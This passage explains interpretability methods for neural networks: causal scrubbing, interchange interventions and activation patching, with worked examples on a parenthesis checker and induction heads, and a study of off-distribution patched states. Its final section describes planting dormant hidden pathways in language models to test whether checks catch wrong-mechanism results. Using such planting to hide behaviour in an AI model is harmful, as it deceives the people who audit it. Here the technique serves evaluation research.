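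If the reference number is 6, the answers are "even" and "above 3". The copy of $z$ that goes to the first reader can be 2, 4 or 6, and the copy that goes to the second can be 4, 5 or 6. The component may therefore pass 2 to the first reader and 5 to the second. The final node still receives an ordinary pair of answers, but they come from two different numbers. Averaged over all reference inputs, the two copies are equal in only 19% of runs, slightly more than the 17% expected from unrelated draws.

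Path patching also gives components two values, but only where the experimenter chooses, whereas causal scrubbing does this by default wherever an important component has several readers. An experimenter who thinks it matters that the copies agree can merge the two readers into a single node, in both the network graph and the interpretation, so that both checks use the same copy of $z$.

### Features with few or no matches

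Causal scrubbing can swap activations only between inputs that agree exactly on a feature. If the feature is very specific, the dataset may contain no other matching input. Redwood gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular last name at three others. Web text probably contains only one such sequence. Scrubbing can then only replace the input with itself, so it randomises nothing at that node and can't test the claim about it.

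Continuous features cause a similar problem, since two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. One solution is to rewrite an activation as a prediction plus an error:

$$Z(x) = \varphi(x) + \big[Z(x) - \varphi(x)\big]$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the activation that the experimenter expects from the feature. Under the hypothesis, only $\varphi(x)$ matters, so the algorithm takes the error term from another input. Redwood did this for a head in the parenthesis checker, where $\varphi$ converts the proportion of open parentheses into a vector. The error keeps its usual size and direction but loses its correlation with the feature. If $\varphi(x)$ predicts the activation poorly, the error term contains useful information and the loss rises.

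Redwood also experimented with a generalised form of the method, in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap and can allow approximate matches. This would suit continuous features better, but several conceptual problems remained, including how to combine two hypotheses.

### How interchange interventions differ

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, while Geiger and colleagues also make swaps that should change it. Their basic operation, the interchange intervention, is mechanically the same as a resampling ablation, but the experimenter also performs the matching intervention on the interpretation and checks whether the two outputs agree.

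Their main example is a task with four shapes, in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one matches. The interpretation checks each pair separately and then compares the results. They built a small neural network by hand to do the same thing, with four neurons for each pair in its first hidden layer.

In one test, the base input is a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". The source input is a square, a pentagon, a triangle and a triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". The experimenter runs the network on the base input but copies the neurons for the second pair from the source, a swap that causal scrubbing would never make. According to the interpretation, both pairs now match, so the network's answer should change to "true", and it does.

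Geiger and colleagues summarise many such tests by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion in which the network and the interpretation give the same output. For a network $L$, an interpretation $H$, and interventions $i$ drawn from a distribution chosen by the experimenter,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_i\big[\,\text{output of } L \text{ under } i \;=\; \text{output of } H \text{ under the matching intervention}\,\big]$$

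Causal abstraction, the relationship this is meant to measure, is stricter because it also requires the intermediate values to correspond after every intervention the experimenter considers.

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions treat correlations between features differently. In the task with shapes, whether the first pair matches is independent of whether the second does (if all 81 inputs are equally likely), so an interchange intervention creates no new combinations of features. In the dataset with two equal numbers, $A'$ and $B'$ always agree. Causal scrubbing keeps this correlation, but an interchange intervention that copies only A from a random source makes them disagree half the time.

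Breaking the agreement between $A'$ and $B'$ can reveal a difference between OR and AND that causal scrubbing misses. As long as $A'$ and $B'$ agree, "at least one number exceeds 3" and "both numbers exceed 3" always have the same answer, so an interpretation in which D computes OR permits the same swaps as one in which it computes AND. The network that adds the two numbers passes the scrubbing test perfectly under either interpretation.

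If we now copy only A from a source, there are 36 combinations of base and source. In 18 of them, both numbers are on the same side of the threshold, and both interpretations predict the network's answer correctly. In the other 18, OR predicts "true" and AND predicts "false". The numbers add up to more than 7 in six of these, where OR is right, and to 7 or less in the other 12, where AND is right. The accuracy is therefore 24 out of 36 (67%) for OR and 30 out of 36 (83%) for AND. Neither interpretation is correct, because the network actually adds the numbers.

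The failures don't obviously count against either interpretation, because they involve the 18 mixed combinations, which never occur in the dataset. Those combinations may be irrelevant to an experimenter who wants to explain the network's behaviour on this dataset, but they are the only informative cases for one who wants to know what D computes in general.

An interchange intervention also gives each component a single value, which all its readers receive, whereas causal scrubbing gives each path its own copy. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, illustrate this with a graph of four nodes. An input node feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output. There are three paths from input to output. Patching B and C from two sources lets the output depend on at most two inputs, but in the treeified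 graph it can depend on three. (Geiger and colleagues also define recursive interchange interventions, which can reproduce path patching, but the experimenter has to specify which connections to separate.)

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect on the output | None | Whatever the interpretation gives |
| Features entering one node | Only combinations found in the dataset | Possibly new combinations |
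| Value of a component with several readers | Can differ between readers | Same for all readers |
| Components outside the hypothesis | Take values from random inputs | Not replaced |
| Choice of inputs | Set by the algorithm | Left to the experimenter |

Neither method is always stricter than the other. Jenner and colleagues compared the two with a third approach and showed that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Separate copies make causal scrubbing more demanding because they let it mix more inputs, but it can't test a claim that forbids all swaps, such as an interpretation in which every node passes on the whole input. The separate copies can also make the time for one scrubbed run grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

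## What happens to a test score when a correlation is broken?

Tests that mix activations from several inputs usually produce a single score, and breaking a correlation can raise or lower that score. Redwood Research published two worked examples of causal scrubbing in 2022, one on a model that checks parentheses and one on a small language model. In the parenthesis checker, broken correlations raise the score in some cases and lower it in others.

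### Loss recovered

Redwood scores a hypothesis by loss recovered, which places the scrubbed network's average loss on a scale between two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

$L_{\text{intact}}$ is the network's ordinary average loss, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its average loss under causal scrubbing. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the average loss when the experimenter shuffles the intact network's outputs across inputs and compares each one with some other input's label. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0% if scrubbing raises it as much as shuffling does.

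The zero point is the loss we would predict if we didn't know how the network worked and could only claim that its outputs were unrelated to its inputs. Redwood Research points out that the score can be negative or exceed 100%, and that it is useful for comparing hypotheses but not very meaningful as a fraction.

The formula uses only average losses, so better answers on some inputs can offset worse answers on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on synthetic graphs with known structure and found that an incorrect hypothesis can recover the full loss this way.

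### The parenthesis checker

The first model is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and decides whether the string is balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one later. The experimenters used random strings, about 26% of which were balanced. The intact model classified 99.99% of the strings correctly. For each hypothesis, they ran 2,000 scrubbed inputs sampled from 100,000 strings.

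A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.
- The horizon test requires that, reading from right to left, the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones.

The string ")(" passes the count test and fails the horizon test, while "()))" does the opposite.

Earlier work on the model had suggested how it applies these tests. At each position, head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) computes the proportion of parentheses from there to the end that are opening ones. The MLPs in the first two layers convert these proportions into test results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then pass the result of the count test to the position where the model gives its answer, and head 2.1 does the same for the horizon test.

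The experimenters began with a broad version of this account and made it more specific in stages. These are the main results:

| Experiment | Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| – | Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the count test, and head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
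| 2b | As 1b, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0's proportion at the first parenthesis | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | As 1b, and head 2.1 reads a separate horizon result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, with a corrected version of the horizon test | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Experiment 1b improved on 1a because its source inputs matched the reference inputs more closely. In 1a, heads 1.0 and 2.0 could take their outputs from any string that had the same count-test result as the reference. For a balanced reference, the source could be ")(()", which has equal counts but starts with a closing parenthesis. Head 2.0 treats strings like this as unbalanced, so the source inserted evidence for the wrong answer. Experiment 1b ruled out these sources for balanced references, and the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

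The experimenters note that they could not have found the problem from 1a's score of 88% alone. The count test and the stricter version are highly correlated on this dataset, so confusing them lowered the score only moderately.

### Small errors at 40 positions

In experiments 1a and 1b, head 2.1's whole output came from one string that agreed with the reference on the horizon test. Experiment 3a tests the more specific hypothesis that the head reads a horizon result at each position and looks for any failure. Under this hypothesis, the head's input at each position can come from a different string, as long as that string has a parenthesis at that position and the same horizon result there. For a reference string of 40 parentheses, the head reads inputs from at least 40 separately drawn strings.

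This raised the loss from 0.30 to 0.97, partly because the hypothesis was slightly wrong about head 0.0. It assumes that the head attends only to the current position and later ones, but the head also attends a little to earlier ones.

Take the string "((((()". From the fifth position onwards it reads "()", which is half opening parentheses, so it passes the horizon test there. But the four parentheses before that position are all opening ones. If head 0.0 gives them 10% of its attention, it measures a proportion of

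$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

This value is above one half, so head 2.1 may detect a failure. That would be a false alarm, because under the hypothesis the string passes at this position. Experiment 3a allows this string as a source for the fifth position of a balanced reference.

This kind of false alarm doesn't occur on a real balanced string. The experimenters proved that for any string with equal counts, the horizon test gives the same result at each position whether or not it accounts for the extra attention. So in ordinary runs on a balanced string, none of the inputs to head 2.1 contain these false alarms. Drawing the inputs separately breaks this correlation, because some of the sources are unbalanced strings that happen to pass at one position.

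One false alarm can be enough to change the answer, since head 2.1 looks for any failure. Suppose that each source has a 2% chance of producing one. With 40 independent sources, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 55\%$$

If all 40 inputs came from one string and their false alarms always occurred together, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run would be only 2%. Both cases have the same marginal distribution at each position and an average of 0.8 false alarms per run, so they differ only in the correlation between positions.

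The measured losses fit this explanation. Breaking the correlation raised the loss on balanced strings from 0.65 in experiment 1b to 3.61 in 3a. It seems to have lowered the loss on unbalanced strings, which was 0.18 in 1b. If 26% of the references were balanced, the overall loss of 0.97 in 3a implies a loss of roughly 0.04 on the unbalanced ones. The exact value is sensitive to rounding, but it should be below 0.1. Extra alarms push the model towards answering "unbalanced", which is correct for about three-quarters of the data.

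Experiment 3b included the extra attention in its definition of the horizon test, so "((((()" was no longer an acceptable source for the fifth position of a balanced string. The loss fell to 0.68, mainly because of improvement on balanced strings. The low score in 3a therefore reflected a real but fairly small mistake in the hypothesis, whose effect the separate draws had magnified.

### Separate draws can also hide errors

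Two further experiments, 3c and 3d, split the inputs to head 2.1 again. At each position, the head reads the sum of the embedding, the outputs of the two earlier attention layers, and the outputs of the two earlier MLPs. In 3a, all of these terms came from the same string, but in 3c and 3d some came from different strings.

| Experiment | Sources for the terms at one position | Loss | Loss recovered |
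|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | One matching string for all terms | 0.97 | 77% |
| 3d | One matching string for attention layer 0 and both MLPs, and a random string for the rest | 0.81 | 81% |
| 3c | A separate matching string for each of attention layer 0 and the two MLPs, and a random string for the rest | 0.69 | 84% |

Both new hypotheses did better than 3a, although we would expect them to do worse because they are more specific and permit more swaps. The improvement in 3c is well outside the reported sampling error, while the one in 3d is only about two standard errors.

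Experiments 3c and 3d both use the original horizon test, so the relevant comparison is with 3a's loss of 0.97, not 3b's 0.68. If the experimenters drew all the terms at each position from one string, either experiment would be the same as 3a.

The experimenters think that the separate draws reduced the effect of the false alarms. In 3a, a single source like "((((()" supplied every term at a position, so all the terms could carry the same misleading signal. In 3c, the terms came from four strings, so they were less likely to all carry it.

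The effect is easy to calculate for two noise terms, $n_1$ and $n_2$, each with variance 1, and with correlation 0.8. When they come from the same input, the variance of their sum is

$$\operatorname{Var}(n_1 + n_2) = 1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6$$

When the noise terms come from separate inputs, their covariance disappears and the variance of the combined noise is 2.0. If this noise is the network's only error and the loss is squared error, the scrubbed network's average loss is 44% lower than the real network's.

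The same calculation can connect the splitting of terms with the splitting of positions. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, and head 2.1 raises a false alarm whenever the sum at any position exceeds 4:

| | Chance of a false alarm at one position | Chance of at least one in 40 independent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms from one source | 1.8% | 51% |
| Each term from its own source | 0.2% | 9% |

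Drawing positions separately creates more chances for an error, while drawing terms separately makes each error less likely. The two kinds of separate sampling can therefore push the same score in opposite directions, though these numbers are only an illustration.

Drawing two terms separately doesn't always improve the score. If each had variance 1 and their correlation were −0.8, one term would usually correct most of the other's error, and the variance of their sum would be 0.4. Separate draws would raise it to 2.0 and make the scrubbed network look worse than the real one.

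Redwood Research describes the first case in a toy model that stores two features in one neuron, so that each feature adds noise to the readout of the other. A hypothesis that treats this noise as one unexplained term gives about the right average loss. If the hypothesis instead splits the noise into two terms and samples them separately, it underestimates how much the noise raises the loss. It could then omit something useful elsewhere in the network and still predict the correct loss, because the two errors would offset each other.

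The experimenters concluded that the better scores in 3c and 3d were not legitimate. Both hypotheses permit separate draws, but they also permit drawing all the terms from the same string, and a good hypothesis should survive either choice. (Their suggested remedy is an adversary who can request the joint draw.)

They also tried a version of 3d in which the output of attention layer 1 came from the same random string at every position. The hypothesis permits this change because the term is unimportant under 3d. The change increased the loss, although they don't report by how much. Sharing a source across positions was harmful here, unlike in the false-alarm example, where it was beneficial.

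One possible reason is that head 2.1 takes a weighted average over positions. Correlated noise affects an average more than uncorrelated noise does, so noise from a single string may add up, while noise from 40 different strings partly cancels.

If the experimenters had compared only this version with 3a, they would have changed two things at once. The layer-1 output would have lost its correlation with the other terms at the same position, and all the layer-1 outputs would have come from one shared random string. This is why they preferred to draw unimportant inputs separately by default. In their other experiments on this model, the choice made very little difference.

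### Induction heads and mismatched attention

The second model is probably the small language model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later used to test induction with path patching. *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads* (2022) describes the same two-layer design and identifies the same previous-token head (0.0) and induction heads (1.5 and 1.6).

The experimenters used text from web documents and measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. They paired each base document with one source document and kept the same pairs throughout to reduce noise when comparing hypotheses. The important paths kept the base document as input, so in practice these tests were close to path patching.

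They also set the zero point for loss recovered differently, by resampling the outputs of the two induction heads instead of shuffling the model's outputs. Resampling raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so a score of 0% means a loss of 0.213, and the whole scale covers a difference of only 0.053.

The initial hypothesis was the standard account of induction, with values and queries from token embeddings and keys from the previous-token head. It recovered 35% of the loss. The experimenters then refined the hypothesis in several steps:

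| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| All layer-0 heads contribute, but only from the relevant token | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Three heads act as if they attend only to the current token | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| The previous-token head's attention depends on the type of context | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

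Some of these gains came from adding paths or tokens that the standard account leaves out, but the increase from 76% to 86% came from restoring a relationship that the scrubbing had broken.

In the second and third hypotheses, the layer-0 heads' attention weights came from the source document, while the relevant tokens came from the base document. This tests whether it matters that a head's attention adapts to the text. It matters a lot for heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every copy of the current token. For example, at the last "Democratic" in a passage about American politics, head 0.2 attended to all the earlier copies as well.

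In the first layer of this model, each copy of a token supplies the same vector to the head's output, so the result is much the same as if the head attended only to the current position. But the source document has different words in different places, so its attention weights don't line up with the copies in the base document. If the source weights give 30% of the attention to the current position, only 30% of the usual signal comes from the current token. The rest of the weight, which would normally go to other copies of that token, goes to positions whose contents come from the source.

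To fix this, the experimenters split each head's output into the output it would produce if it attended only to the current token, and the remainder. They took the first part from the base document and the second from the source. The query score rose from 87% to 97%, and the combined score from 76% to 86%.

Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head completely intact for the queries and keys gave a combined score of 91%. The rewritten version recovered most of that improvement and is more specific about what the three heads do.

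The last step in the table used feature matching. The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. For example, after an apostrophe that takes up two tokens, it can skip back to the word before the apostrophe. The experimenters used a few simple rules to sort positions into "typical" and "atypical", then took the head's attention from a source where that position had the same type. This added three points to both the key score and the combined score, even though the rules missed many cases.

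Even given these results, the standard account is incomplete, because the model uses several recent tokens and several layer-0 heads that the account omits. But how much an omission lowers the score depends partly on what replaces the missing information. A head whose attention has nearly the same effect in every document can look highly variable when its attention weights come from one document and its tokens from another.

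The percentages are also hard to compare across experiments. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a very similar initial hypothesis lower scores on every part, and 28% overall. Their score averages the absolute change in loss on each example, so increases and decreases cannot cancel, while loss recovered compares only the average losses. This difference may explain part of the gap. Their data also differed, because they did not restrict the main test to tokens where induction is helpful.

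Scores from the two causal scrubbing examples are also hard to compare with each other, because one percentage point equals about 0.0005 of loss in the induction experiments and 0.043 in the parenthesis experiments, roughly 80 times as much. The induction hypothesis that scored 86% left about 0.007 of loss unexplained, while the parenthesis hypothesis that scored 72% left 1.22.

### Worse than a constant guess

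The 72% hypothesis about the parenthesis checker combined experiments 2b and 3b. The experimenters observed that its loss, 1.22, was roughly the sum of the losses in those two experiments, 0.53 and 0.68. But both experiments started from 1b, which already had a loss of 0.30, so the sum counts that loss twice. If we count it once, we would expect a combined loss of about 0.91. The combined hypothesis was more damaging than we would expect from the two experiments separately.

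Its loss was also worse than that of a model that ignores the string entirely. If such a model always gives a 26% probability to "balanced", its average loss is

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

This constant guess would score about 87% on the scale of loss recovered. All the experiments that split head 2.1's input by position score below that. Experiments 1a and 2b score only slightly above it, by margins similar to their sampling errors. Among the hypotheses in the main table, only 1b is clearly better than a constant guess.

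The constant guess scores so well because the zero point is a very high loss. The intact model is almost certain of every answer. After shuffling, about 39% of those answers are wrong, and each adds about 11 units of loss, meaning the model gave the correct answer a probability of less than 1 in 50,000. A cautious guess avoids such large losses, so it scores near the top of the scale without containing any information about the string.

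The experimenters acknowledged after publication that they should have included this comparison. They still considered the 72% result meaningful. Scrubbing preserves the variation in the model's activations, and the model's predictions remain very confident, so wrong ones add a lot to the loss. They expected a simple recalibration of the scrubbed model's probabilities to bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

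The accuracy figures give this reply some support. The scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right about 74% of the time. We can also put a limit on the loss after recalibration. If we keep only the scrubbed model's yes-or-no answers and attach the best possible probabilities to them, an error rate of 18% guarantees an average loss of at most

$$-(0.18 \ln 0.18 + 0.82 \ln 0.82) \approx 0.471$$

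This is lower than 0.573, so the scrubbed model's answers do contain information about the string. It is less clear whether recalibration would do "much" better, since the experimenters expected this but did not measure it.

Recalibration would also change what the test measures. Loss recovered measures how well the hypothesis explains the original model's low loss, including the model's well-founded confidence. By that standard, a hypothesis that reduces accuracy from 99.99% to 82% is missing a lot, even if some of the drop comes from unfamiliar combinations of activations. A colleague who had worked on the project's software accepted that such tests could be useful, but thought nobody else should be expected to care about worse-than-constant scores without very extensive justification.

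## Do the patched activations stay on-distribution?

Two recent papers describe causal scrubbing in opposite ways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, write that it resamples activations to keep tests on-distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and three colleagues at Stanford, lists it among methods that deliberately put a network into unnatural states. Both can be right, because people use "on-distribution" for at least three different claims:

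- Each replaced activation is natural, meaning that its component produces values like it on ordinary inputs.
- The inputs to each node are jointly natural, meaning that ordinary inputs give the node similar combinations about as often.
- The whole state is natural, meaning that a single ordinary input could produce every activation in the network.

A natural whole state implies natural inputs at every node, and natural joint inputs imply natural single activations. Neither implication works in reverse.

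| Scheme | Each replaced activation | Joint inputs to each node | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | Often unnatural | Not secured | Not secured |
| Resampling, separate random sources | Natural | Only if the inputs are normally independent | Not secured |
| Resampling, one random source | Natural | Also at nodes that read only replaced activations | Not secured |
| Resampling, source matched on a feature | Natural | Also where the feature explains all the correlation | Not secured |
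| Path patching | Usually natural | Not secured at the patched reader | Impossible where a component has two different values |
| Causal scrubbing | Natural if unimportant | Secured for features, not for activations | Not secured |
| Copying one whole layer from one source | Natural | Natural from that layer on | Natural from that layer on |

Nodes that read only replaced activations are rare in a transformer, because the residual stream still contains the base input's embedding even if the experimenter copies every earlier head's output from one source input.

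The patch in the last row is an exception because it replaces everything that later layers can read. If the experimenter copies the residual stream at every position of one layer from a source of the same length, the rest of the network continues the source's run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a layer a complete cut and show that patching it changes the output exactly as much as replacing the whole input does. This patch creates no mismatch, but the experimenter also learns nothing from it about any individual component.

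### How natural values combine into an unnatural one

Grant and colleagues give a simple geometric argument. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and its natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points $(0.8, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.8)$ both lie inside, about 0.94 from the centre. If the experimenter takes the first coordinate from one point and the second from the other, the result is $(0.8, 0.8)$, and

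$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.13$$

The patched point is outside the disc, although each of its coordinates occurs in natural points. In the worst case, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ combine to $(1, 1)$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. If the natural points are spread evenly over the disc and the experimenter pairs them at random, a share of $\tfrac{1}{2} - 4/\pi^2$, or about 9.5%, of the patched points fall outside.

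In general, patching is guaranteed to stay inside a region only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. This is because we can build any such combination by copying coordinates one at a time into a single vector, each from a natural point with the required value. If no copy ever leaves the region, the combination must be inside it. Among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

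The theorem concerns which values are possible, not how often they occur. In the earlier example of two normal activations with correlation 0.8, every pair of values is possible, so patching never produces an impossible pair. But it makes large mismatches between the two activations far more common.

Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three methods cause in language models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, and the second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which part of an activation to copy from the source by training until the patched network gives the answer a high-level model predicts.

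One of the two main measures was the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between each altered activation and the natural one it should resemble. The other was the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the average distance the points in one set of activations would have to move to match another set. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

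This is good evidence that such interventions often produce unnatural activations, but none of the three methods is a plain resampling ablation. DAS is the closest because it copies values from a real run, but it uses a trained search to choose which parts to copy.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues don't treat all divergence as a problem. A change $v$ to an activation is harmless to the overall computation if later layers, written as a function $\psi$, give the same result without it:

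$$\psi(h + v) = \psi(h) \quad \text{for every natural } h$$

For example, suppose later layers use only the sign of one activation, and this activation normally rises with another. If the experimenter replaces its value of 5 with 2 and leaves the other activation high, the resulting pair may never occur in ordinary runs. The output still doesn't change, because both 5 and 2 are positive.

Divergence is pernicious if it produces a result through a computation that the network doesn't ordinarily use. The paper's appendix gives an example that is close to a resampling ablation. A network makes a decision according to the sign of

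$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

On natural inputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine the decision. Take a base activation of $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which gives $y = 1$, and a source activation of $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, which gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the source produces $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and

$$y = 1 - 3 + 1 = -1$$

The network now gives the source's answer because the patch broke a cancellation, but the experimenter may wrongly conclude that $h_2$ carries the decision. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, though partial cancellation does occur, as in the sparse autoencoder features described earlier.

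A patch can also switch on a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that stays inactive on all natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output when activated. Experimenters can miss the problem because it may appear only in some contexts. In one of the paper's small networks, a patched activation gives the expected class when a separate context signal is below 0.75, but a third class when the signal is between 0.75 and 1. The signal never has that effect in ordinary runs.

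Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out by the end of a layer is harmless to claims about the layer's output, but it may mislead someone studying the individual weights inside the layer.

### The subspace-patching dispute

The idea of a hidden pathway goes back to a dispute about patching part of a vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can give the expected result because the direction combines two parts that don't matter in ordinary runs. One part varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the other could affect the output but is normally dormant.

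Their illustration has three hidden neurons. A network with the properties they describe is

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

With base input 1 and source input 3, the hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$. Copying the source's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 1. The state becomes $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output becomes 3, the same as the source's, even though only $h_3$ carries the input to the output in an ordinary run. One of the paper's checks for this illusion is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. Here that leaves only $h_2$ to copy, and the patch has no effect because $h_2$ is 0 in both runs.

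Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to Liu and Chen, they disputed how common such cases are in practice.

Tanyel and Ayvaz have since studied why patching a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than patching the whole activation does. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-neuron network, patching along $(1, 1, 0)$ raises the output by 2, patching along $(1, -1, 0)$ lowers it by 2, and patching $h_3$ raises it by 2, so patching the whole state raises it by 2.

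Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find the parts with the largest effects. On a film-review task in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the network's own effect, and most of this excess disappeared in the models they tested, so the search for a direction is a large part of the problem. A resampling ablation of heads chosen in advance involves no search, but it can still break a natural cancellation.

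### What distance measures miss

An obvious check is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. Straight-line distance ignores correlations, so experimenters often use Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean $\mu$ relative to the usual variation in each direction:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. For two activations with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the points $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -1.5)$ are the same straight-line distance from the mean. The second point has a larger Mahalanobis distance, 4.7 compared with 1.6, because it breaks the correlation.

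A measure of whether patched activations are off-distribution can detect a mismatch only if it includes both the resampled head's activation and the activations it might not match. Measuring the resampled head alone would show nothing unusual, because any mismatch is between that head and the rest of the network.

Mahalanobis distance also treats the natural activations as one cloud around their mean. For the activation described earlier, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, the mean of 0 gets a distance of 0 and the real values get a distance of 1, so a value that never occurs is rated the most typical. Measuring the distance to the nearest natural activation avoids this error, as does a local PCA distance, which fits a flat surface through nearby natural activations and measures how far the patched one is from it. But none of these measures accounts for which differences later layers use, so harmless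 and pernicious divergence can get similar scores.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for studying reward models, the networks that score responses when developers train a language model. It uses Mahalanobis distance to check whether each patched activation is far from natural data. If it is, the library labels the divergence harmless when the patch has a small effect and pernicious when it has a large one. These labels may be useful for choosing which results to inspect, but effect size is a poor guide to mechanism. Patching a component that matters should have a large effect, and a small effect in the tested contexts doesn't rule out a larger one in other contexts.

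### Planted pathways

To find out whether any check can identify successes that come from the wrong mechanism, an experimenter needs cases where the mechanism is known. Liu and Chen created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads a direction $u$ of the normalised activation $\tilde{x}$ in a later layer and computes

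$$a = \max(0,\; u^\top \tilde{x} - b)$$

The threshold $b$ is set slightly above the highest value of $u^\top \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers don't change. A patch can push $u^\top \tilde{x}$ above the threshold, and the unit then affects the output, often by favouring one of the two answers.

One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that", and another was to choose a singular or plural verb. The interventions altered the residual stream at one token. They included full copies from a source prompt, average differences between conditions, and several versions of DAS. An intervention succeeded if the model gave the source's answer. A success counted as wrong-mechanism if the answer changed back when Liu and Chen switched off the planted units.

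They then tested how well different scores could separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A result of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and below 0.5 means the wrong-mechanism successes looked more natural than the genuine ones. The table gives the range of average results across models and tasks. In the middle column, planted pathways activated new units or could push existing neurons outside their usual range. In the right-hand column, they changed 128 existing neurons but kept each within its usual range, so only the combination was unnatural.

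| Check | Individual neurons out of range | Only the combination unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to their usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting onto nearby natural activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

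The nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances were often worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest this is because the planted units let a small, typical-looking change alter the answer, while genuine successes often needed larger changes.

The algorithm from Grant and colleagues takes the part of a patched activation that lies off the local surface of natural activations and adds it to other natural activations. If the output barely changes, the algorithm classifies the divergence as harmless. It did better when individual neurons went out of range, but usually failed when only their combination was unnatural.

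Liu and Chen's own method reruns the patched network and clamps each later MLP neuron at the last token to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This worked well when the pathways were visible in individual neurons, but those results are an upper bound. In the simplest version of the benchmark, clamping switches off the planted units almost directly, which is close to how Liu and Chen defined the correct label.

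The right-hand column is more relevant to resampling because it has the same structure on a small scale, with values that are natural individually but not together. Clamping each neuron to its range can't remove an unnatural combination of values that are each within range. Clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones raised the score to 0.73 or more in most cases, but it was still only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

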